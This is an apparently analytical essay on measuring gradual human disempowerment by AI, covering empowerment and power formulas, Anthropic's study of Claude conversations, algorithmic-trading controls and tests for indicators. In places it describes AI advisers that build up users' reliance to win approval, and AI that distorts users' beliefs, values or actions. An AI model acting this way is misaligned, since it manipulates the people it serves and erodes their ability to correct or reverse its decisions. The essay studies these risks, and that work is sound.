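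The formula is easy to apply when someone makes one lasting choice. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, a person with no choice gets ½ on average. A person who can choose between two outcomes gets ⅔, and one who can choose among *n* outcomes gets *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

The two measures can make the same loss look very different. In the table, the AI's shortlist is unrelated to what the recruiter wants.

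| Applicants the recruiter can choose from | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

When AI cuts the list to five, the recruiter loses 65% of their empowerment but only 16% of their power. In Turner and colleagues' measure of power, the first few options add most of the value, so a recruiter who needs a good candidate is still fairly well off with five. Empowerment better describes the position of a recruiter who wants one particular person.

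Both measures also depend on the analyst's choices. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary time horizon. Their own measure requires the analyst to assume which goals people might have and how likely each one is.

### Control that nobody can use

A more serious objection is that control is of little use to someone who can't predict its effects. The remote control with unexplained buttons, mentioned earlier, is an extreme case. If it has a million buttons and each does something different, its owner has about 20 bits of empowerment and a power close to 1. But an owner who presses buttons at random gets an average result of ½, the same as a person with no choice at all.

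Turner and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but we wouldn't say a buyer has the power to win. They suggest calculating power from the best plan the person knows. In one of their examples, an agent can reach five end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action among an astronomical number. If the end states have random values between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing has a power of ½. This rises to ¾ once it can reach three of the states reliably, and to ⅚ once it can reach all five.

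The agent's options never changed, so it gained power only by learning. In the world Bales mentions, people would lose power in the opposite way, because they would no longer understand events well enough to shape them.

Asking people how much control they have wouldn't reliably show how much they actually have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. For example, a claimant may be confident that appeals work even though the office throws them away.

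### Recent attempts to measure human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take people's limits into account from the start. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people actually behave, mistakes included. With the exponent they recommend, the formula is:

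**individual power = log₂(the sum of C² over all goals)**

Squaring C gives more weight to outcomes a person can achieve reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can achieve any of the four with a probability of 50%. The sum of the squares is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so this person has zero bits of power.

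Measuring a whole population is harder, because one person's control can depend on what others do. Two people who share a thermostat can't both set the temperature. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the standard definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Heitzig and Potham calculate each person's power given how others are likely to behave, then combine the results in a way that penalises inequality. In its simplest form:

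**group power = −log₂(the sum of 2^(−individual power) over all people)**

If two people have 3 bits each, their group power is 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, their group power is about zero, although the average is 3 bits in both cases. Such an indicator would fall if AI concentrated power among a few people. It also falls whenever the population grows, so analysts could compare only groups of the same size.

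Heitzig and Potham designed these formulas as a goal for AI systems. They argue that a system trying to preserve human power would accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Their paper is theoretical, and applying the formulas to a real country would require a model of what its people might want and how likely they are to get it.

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven switches, none of which helps with any goal. Another makes all four goals achievable. The switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the second assistant only 3.7, so an AI that maximised empowerment would offer the switches.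 Similarly, an indicator that counted people's options could rise because an app added settings nobody needed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a measure that a company could calculate from its logs:

**score = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))**

Here *p* is the share of sessions in which users achieve their goal, and *q* is the share of all possible goals that a typical outcome satisfies. The score is a lower bound, in bits, on how much the outcomes reveal about what users wanted.

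If users succeed 80% of the time and a typical outcome satisfies 20% of the possible goals, the score is 1.2 bits. If a typical outcome satisfies 80% of the goals, the score is zero, even though users still succeed 80% of the time. Most would have been satisfied whatever they wanted, so their success is no evidence of influence. Few satisfaction surveys could distinguish these two situations.

Interpreting the score requires *p* and *q*, because the score is also positive when users get what they want less often than they would by chance. The company also needs to know what each user was trying to achieve, which a log may not record.

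### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what they can guarantee no matter what an AI adviser tells them. He rejects Turner and colleagues' measure because it depends on assumptions about which goals are likely. Suppose someone could always get the right result alone but follows AI advice 30% of the time without checking it. They can guarantee the right result only 70% of the time, because the advice could be wrong every time they follow it. This holds even if the adviser has never been wrong, because the person now depends on the adviser continuing to be right.

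The quantity to track is therefore ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. In Oberman's model it changes with use:

**next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)**

η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 10% and δ at 5%, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 54% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually 67%. A test on the day the product launched would have found nothing wrong.

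The length of the relationship matters too. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser rewarded for users' approval has a reason to build up their reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A product that passes a test with short sessions could therefore behave differently once its developer gives it a longer memory.

The model leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, such as a driver who sees a suggested detour, infers that there is traffic and picks another route. It also assumes that what people want stays the same.

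### Signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their judgments about what matters aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

An AI could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature against their own values, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

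Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these losses. They studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

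The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of the validation cases. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass in every case except those the human rated severe.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
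| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken an action that didn't fit their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, society and culture | About 5% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, software development | Below 1% |

Anthropic reported severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If one ordinary conversation in 2,000 were wrongly rated severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate for beliefs. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

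Around 40% of the conversations were about software, so the overall rate would rise if coding kept moving out of the chat product. Rates for each subject are therefore better for tracking a trend.

### More flagged conversations, and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase.

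The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to share personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

Model improvements alone could produce such a rise. Suppose 5 of 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 40 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models cut those complaints to 10, the same 5 would be about 7% of the remaining 70. A monthly random sample that doesn't depend on ratings would avoid this problem.

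Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. They also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their own values. People may rate a conversation highly because they haven't noticed the harm. Some may also sincerely want to defer to AI, which the definition allows as long as the result fits their values.

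An AI company can't use approval ratings to show that its users are keeping their influence, and training a model to get higher ratings could reduce that influence. The researchers tested this risk on prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They selected the answers scored highest by a model Anthropic trained to predict which answers are better, and the share of disempowering answers didn't change much.

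### Why conversations can't measure control over institutions

The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one to the next or see most of what people did afterwards. Like a usage index, the study leaves out decisions made elsewhere, such as when an automated system refuses someone a loan.

Even a complete record of everyone's conversations would not show how institutions respond. Suppose 1,000 residents write to their town council about the forest. They all understand the facts, and their letters say exactly what they believe. None of them is disempowered by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, but they have no influence over the forest if the council has handed the decision to an AI system that ignores letters.

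The opposite can also happen. If AI drafts all 1,000 letters and misstates what the residents want, the residents are situationally disempowered, even if the council reads every letter and votes accordingly. To find out whether the residents control what happens to the forest, researchers would have to check whether the letters express the residents' views and whether different letters would have changed the vote.

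## Choosing indicators that separate disempowerment from adoption

Counting the AI-drafted letters would not show whether the residents had any influence over the forest. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar objection to many proposed metrics, which rise whether AI helps people or displaces them. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, collects metrics of AI's influence on important functions of society as signs of gradual disempowerment. But AI can gain influence without people losing any, as when the bank in the earlier example used software to offer very small loans for the first time.

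The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. An analyst can also ask the same four questions about every proposed indicator.

### Four tests

1. The outcome test: does the indicator concern outcomes that matter to people?
2. The influence test: could people have changed the result?
3. The reversal test: could people take the decision back, and at what cost?
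4. The response test: do outcomes still change when people's wishes change?

Suppose a town council lets an AI system decide planning applications. The share of council emails that AI drafts fails the outcome test, because it hardly matters to residents whether a person or an AI wrote an email. AI's share of planning decisions passes that test, but it doesn't show whether a councillor could have stopped a bad decision. An indicator passes the influence test only if it includes evidence of what people can change, such as how often councillors block applications that the system wrongly approved.

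The right to switch off an AI system is of little use if nobody is left to do its work. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month. If each claim would take an official 20 minutes, the office would need 26 officials working 130 hours a month to replace the AI. If it has kept only eight, they can decide about 3,100 claims a month, and the other 6,900 join a waiting list. If hiring and training another 18 takes six months, the list will grow to about 41,000. A private firm would also risk losing customers to rivals that still used AI. But people may be able to take decisions back without doing the work by hand, by switching to another supplier's AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list replacement options among the things that can keep delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment. Switching doesn't help if every supplier's system has the same fault.

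The response test compares two changes:

**responsiveness = change in outcomes ÷ change in what people want**

Suppose that before the council used AI, support for new housing rose by 20 percentage points and the approval rate rose by 10, a responsiveness of 0.5. After the council hands the decisions to AI, support rises by another 20 points but the approval rate rises by only 2, so responsiveness drops to 0.1. AI may not be the cause, since a new national law or a shortage of land could also hold approvals down. To check, the council could run the system on the same 200 applications under its old and new instructions and count how many results change.

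The influence and response tests can give different results. If the AI system followed opinion polls, its decisions would respond to residents' wishes even if no councillor could overrule it. If councillors can veto any approval but never see the applications the system rejects, they have some influence, but they can't get more homes built.

### Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to place orders, at what price and in what quantity. Australia's financial markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithmic trading makes up about 85% of trading in Australian shares, 94% in futures on the country's main share index and 46% in three-year government bond futures. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that algorithms account for over half of share trading on India's National Stock Exchange, after a fourfold rise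 in a decade. For American shares, The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites 2022 estimates of 60% to 73%.

These shares are hard to compare, partly because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If algorithms place 60% of the buy orders and 60% of the sell orders, and the orders match at random, then 84% of trades have an algorithm on at least one side and 36% have one on both. An analyst could report 36%, 60% or 84% for the same market.

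These percentages also don't show who made the important choices. Suppose a pension fund's manager decides to sell a million shares, and a broker's algorithm splits the sale into 5,000 trades. The sale is 100% algorithmic by volume, but a person decided what to sell, how much and by when. The algorithm might also be a fixed set of rules that people wrote, with no AI in it.

Small trades seldom matter individually, but millions of them together can. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) describes studies in which the fastest kind of algorithmic trading affected companies' financing costs and investment decisions, though the effects differed between studies. An indicator that covered these effects would pass the outcome test, unlike a count of trades.

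People influence algorithmic trading mostly by setting limits in advance. Under the rules of ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, futures firms must set limits on orders or positions and reject orders that exceed them. Firms that trade shares must be able to suspend their automated orders immediately, and ASIC can require them to do so. In August 2025, ASIC proposed requiring "kill switches" for misbehaving trading algorithms. Such controls can differ even where algorithms' share of trading is the same. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance because national supervisors were overseeing these controls differently (ESMA, 2026).

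Exchanges can halt all trading. On 6 November 2026, the Korea Exchange halted trading on its main market for 20 minutes after the KOSPI index fell more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It was the exchange's tenth such halt of the year. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that soon after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted program trading, in which computers place batches of orders.

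These halts show that people can build a working pause mechanism into an automated market, but not that they could run the market without algorithms, because a halt stops human traders too and the algorithms return afterwards. Removing a single firm is also a weak reversal test. In July 2025, India's regulator temporarily barred Jane Street, a large American trading firm that relies on algorithms. Business Standard reported that derivatives trading was picking up again by August. The market could do without Jane Street, but other firms' algorithms had kept trading.

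Algorithmic trading does best on the response test, because if a pension fund decides to drop its tobacco shares, its broker's algorithms will sell them. That could change if AI agents began choosing what to own and how much risk to take. Human traders think such agents are a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they also have an interest in keeping their jobs (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*). If agents did start making these choices, algorithms' share of trading volume could still stay at 85%, so a better indicator would record who sets the goals, the risk limits and the conditions for stopping.

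### AI-written code and a new ranking rule

Suppose a shop owner who can't code asks AI to build a program that tracks her stock. AI writes all the code, yet she can now do something she couldn't do before. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, 82% reported a similar gain, saying AI had improved the scope of their work.

The shop owner's influence depends on whether she can get the program she has in mind. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an artist who can realise a particular vision as empowered, and someone who prompts an image generator as closer to a curator choosing among its results. A researcher could test this by having the shop owner write down five changes she wants before she asks for them, then checking how many the finished program contains. If she gets all five, she has a lot of influence over the code, even though she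 wrote none of it.

The reversal test is harder for her to pass because she can't repair the program herself. She could still hire a programmer or use another company's AI if the code is readable and she has a copy. The percentage of code that AI wrote doesn't show whether she could do any of these things.

Influence can also shift when AI use doesn't rise. Suppose a news app already uses AI to rank every story, and its staff change one rule so that stories with many comments outrank stories from the reader's town. The number of local stories in a typical reader's top ten falls from four to one. AI still ranks every story, and readers may spend just as long on the app, so measures of adoption would not change.

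A response test could show whether readers have lost influence. The app could ask a random group of readers to choose "more local news" in their settings, if they want it, and compare what they see with what other readers see. If those who choose it get four local stories again, they can still shape their news, but if they still get one, the setting has no effect.

The result of the reversal test depends on whose power the analyst is measuring. The app's staff can restore the old rule in an afternoon, but readers can only complain or leave, so readers have lost influence to the staff rather than to AI. An indicator of whether "people" can reverse a decision would miss this difference, so it has to specify which people.

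### Why optimistic users can't settle the question

Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of each person's Claude sessions. People who automated a larger share of their sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, and meaning, autonomy and human interaction at work over the next year. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job. These people were also more likely to report that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else.

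This is evidence against the view that people who delegate a lot generally feel they are losing out. Users also know things that logs don't record, such as what they wanted and whether they got it. But AI enthusiasts may both delegate more to AI and expect more from it. Anthropic found similar results after controlling for how long people had used Claude, though that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm.

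The sample is also a poor guide to the wider population. It includes only Claude users with at least five recent sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude would not be in the data.

A larger problem is that respondents were predicting their own prospects, while disempowerment can affect people as a group. A worker who delegates early may outperform colleagues and get a raise, but workers can't all outperform each other. There is a hint of this gap in the survey, where only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

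People also can't report losses they haven't noticed. A job applicant may never learn that AI moved their application to the bottom of the list, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning more. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them. People can also underestimate the power they have, as when a claimant feels powerless without knowing that most appeals succeed.

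Survey questions about events would provide better evidence than questions about feelings. A survey could ask whether someone tried to change a decision in the past year, how long it took and what happened. Researchers could then check a sample of the answers against official records.

### Comparing the candidates

None of the main candidates passes all four tests.

| Indicator | What it measures | Tests it passes | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
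|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share of AI use | How often users hand over a task with little input | None | AI companies | It rises when AI does more of what users want |
| AI's decision share, weighted by stake | How much AI settles within a defined set of decisions | Outcome | Agencies and firms | Nominal review can make it too low |
| Labor share | Workers' part of national income | Outcome | Statistical agencies | It can fall for reasons other than AI |
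| Override rate | How often reviewers reject AI's proposals | Influence, in part | Agencies and firms | Accurate AI and careless review both lower it |
| Catch rate in a seeded-flaw test | How many planted errors reviewers stop | Outcome and influence, if the cases are consequential | Whoever runs the test | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Decisive coalitions made up only of people | Ways people can settle a choice without AI's agreement | Influence | Boards, committees and legislatures | Human members may simply follow AI's advice |
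| Capacity without AI | How much of the normal work staff can still do | Reversal | Agencies and firms | Staff may prepare for the test |
| Time to correct a wrong decision | How long the person affected waits for a remedy | Outcome and reversal | Agencies and courts | It omits people who never appeal |
| Responsiveness | How far outcomes follow a change in people's wishes | Outcome and response | Agencies, platforms and outside researchers | Something else may have changed the outcomes |
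| Distortion in conversations with AI | Signs that AI distorts users' beliefs, values or actions | Outcome | AI companies | It omits decisions made outside the chat |
| Self-reported control | How much influence people think they have | Influence, in part | Survey organisations | People can't report on options they never saw |

The most accessible data mostly measure adoption. To find out whether people could change or reverse a decision, an analyst usually needs help from the institution that made it, and that institution may not want to find out. Official sources can also disappear. Australian share-trading firms had to notify their regulator, ASIC, each year about their automated order systems, but in 2025 ASIC proposed dropping this requirement to reduce the burden on firms.

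### Two offices with the same adoption curve

Suppose two benefits offices use AI to help decide whether to end people's payments. These decisions matter to claimants, so any indicator based on them is likely to pass the outcome test. Each office publishes the share of these decisions made by AI, weighted by what is at stake, and counts a decision as AI's only if no official touched the case.

Each office also runs a review test and two reversal tests. An outside auditor plants 150 errors a year among the AI's proposals and counts how many the officials stop. One day a year, without warning, staff work without AI, which shows whether the office could go back to making its own decisions. The time it takes to restore a wrongly ended payment shows whether a claimant can get a decision reversed. When legislators change the rules, the office records how long its decisions take to reflect the change.

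In both offices, AI use rises from 20% of cases in the first year to 45%, 70% and then 90%.

| Measure | Both offices, year 1 | Northern office, year 4 | Southern office, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the office uses AI | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| AI's decision share, by stake | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Planted errors that officials stop | 70% | 75% | 20% |
| Normal workload that staff complete without AI | 95% | 80% | 30% |
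| Median time to restore a wrongly ended payment | 20 days | 8 days | 45 days |
| Affected cases that follow a new rule within a month | 90% | 95% | 55% |

The northern office has delegated many decisions without losing much control. Its officials still stop most errors, and claimants get mistakes corrected sooner than before. With only 150 planted errors, the rise in its catch rate from 70% to 75% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that review has improved. The drop in what staff can do without AI deserves attention, but the office could still manage most of its work for a while.

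The southern office has lost much of its control. Suppose officials in each office review 1,000 AI proposals, 40 of which are wrong, and stop real errors as often as planted ones. The northern office would then let 10 wrong decisions through and the southern office 32. If every affected claimant waits the median time, northern claimants go a total of 80 days without their payments and southern claimants 1,440. The southern office's published figure for AI's share of decisions is also too low, because its officials approve many cases without really reviewing them.

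The last row suggests one way this could happen. If the southern office's AI learned from old decisions, it may keep proposing to end payments that the new rule protects. Officials who approve most proposals would then enforce a policy that legislators have repealed.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the decline. The southern office may have lost staff to budget cuts, or the auditor may have planted harder errors there. The government could test this by introducing AI in similar offices at different times, having the same auditor plant equally difficult errors in each, and checking whether the decline begins when an office starts using AI.

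The order in which the indicators fall is also informative. If staff could do less and less without AI but still stopped most errors, the office's current decisions would be sound, but it would be losing its ability to change course. An office that tracked only decision quality would notice this loss too late.

### Objections

Critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis can argue that people lose nothing by delegating to AI that does what they want. Someone who hires a good accountant still controls their money, and may have more time for things they care about. Under the four tests, delegation that people can influence, reverse and redirect doesn't count as disempowerment, however much of it there is.

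AI that serves people well but can't be removed is a harder case. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* cites Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs called Minds look after people who have no actual power over them. The commenter asks whether these people are empowered, pets or both. Their society might pass the response test but fail the reversal test.

The best argument for caring about reversal even then is that it works as insurance. If there is a 1% chance each year that an AI system stops serving its users, the chance of it happening within 50 years is 39%. People who can take their decisions back would then suffer a setback instead of a harm they might have no way to remedy. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero could reasonably give the reversal test less weight.

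Another objection is that an index combining several indicators hides value judgments in its weights. Suppose one office stops 80% of planted errors but could do only 40% of its work without AI, while another stops 50% and could do 75%. With equal weights, the second office scores higher, at 62.5 against 60. If stopping errors counts double, the first office scores higher, at 67 against 58. Readers who see only the index won't know that the ranking depends on the weights.

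Supporters of an index can fairly reply that one number gets more attention than a table, and that readers of a table will apply their own weights anyway. A publisher who wants an index could print it beside the separate indicators and show how the ranking changes under different weights. A simpler option is to announce in advance how large a fall in any one indicator will trigger an investigation, so that a good result elsewhere can't cancel it out.

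Publishing a target also gives people a reason to manipulate the result. An office that has to catch 80% of planted errors could plant easier ones, and one that has to override AI more often could reject sound proposals. Some American agencies reclassified their AI systems when the "high-impact" label brought extra duties.

The indicators are harder to manipulate when an outsider chooses the planted errors and the day without AI. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate also helps, because officials can then score well only by telling good proposals from bad ones. An official who rejects 30% of proposals at random will catch about 30% of the errors but also reject about 30% of the sound proposals, for a score of about zero. These precautions cost money, and an institution can still neglect whatever nobody measures. The safest approach is to use the indicators to decide where to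 investigate, without attaching automatic rewards or penalties to them.

Many people had little influence before AI, so returning to the old arrangements may not be worth much to them. If officials caught only 20% of errors when junior staff prepared the cases, and still catch 20% now that AI prepares them, the review is poor, but AI didn't make it worse. An analyst should therefore compare each indicator with both its level before AI and a standard that people would accept.

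AI could also give more influence to people who had very little. Suppose 10% of claimants have lawyers and win 60% of their appeals, while the rest win 20%. The overall success rate is 24%. If AI helps people without lawyers prepare their cases and they win 40%, the overall rate rises to 42% and the gap narrows. If AI helps only the lawyers, and their clients win 90%, the overall rate still rises, to 27%, but the 90% of claimants without lawyers gain nothing. Publishing the indicators separately for different groups would show which groups had gained.
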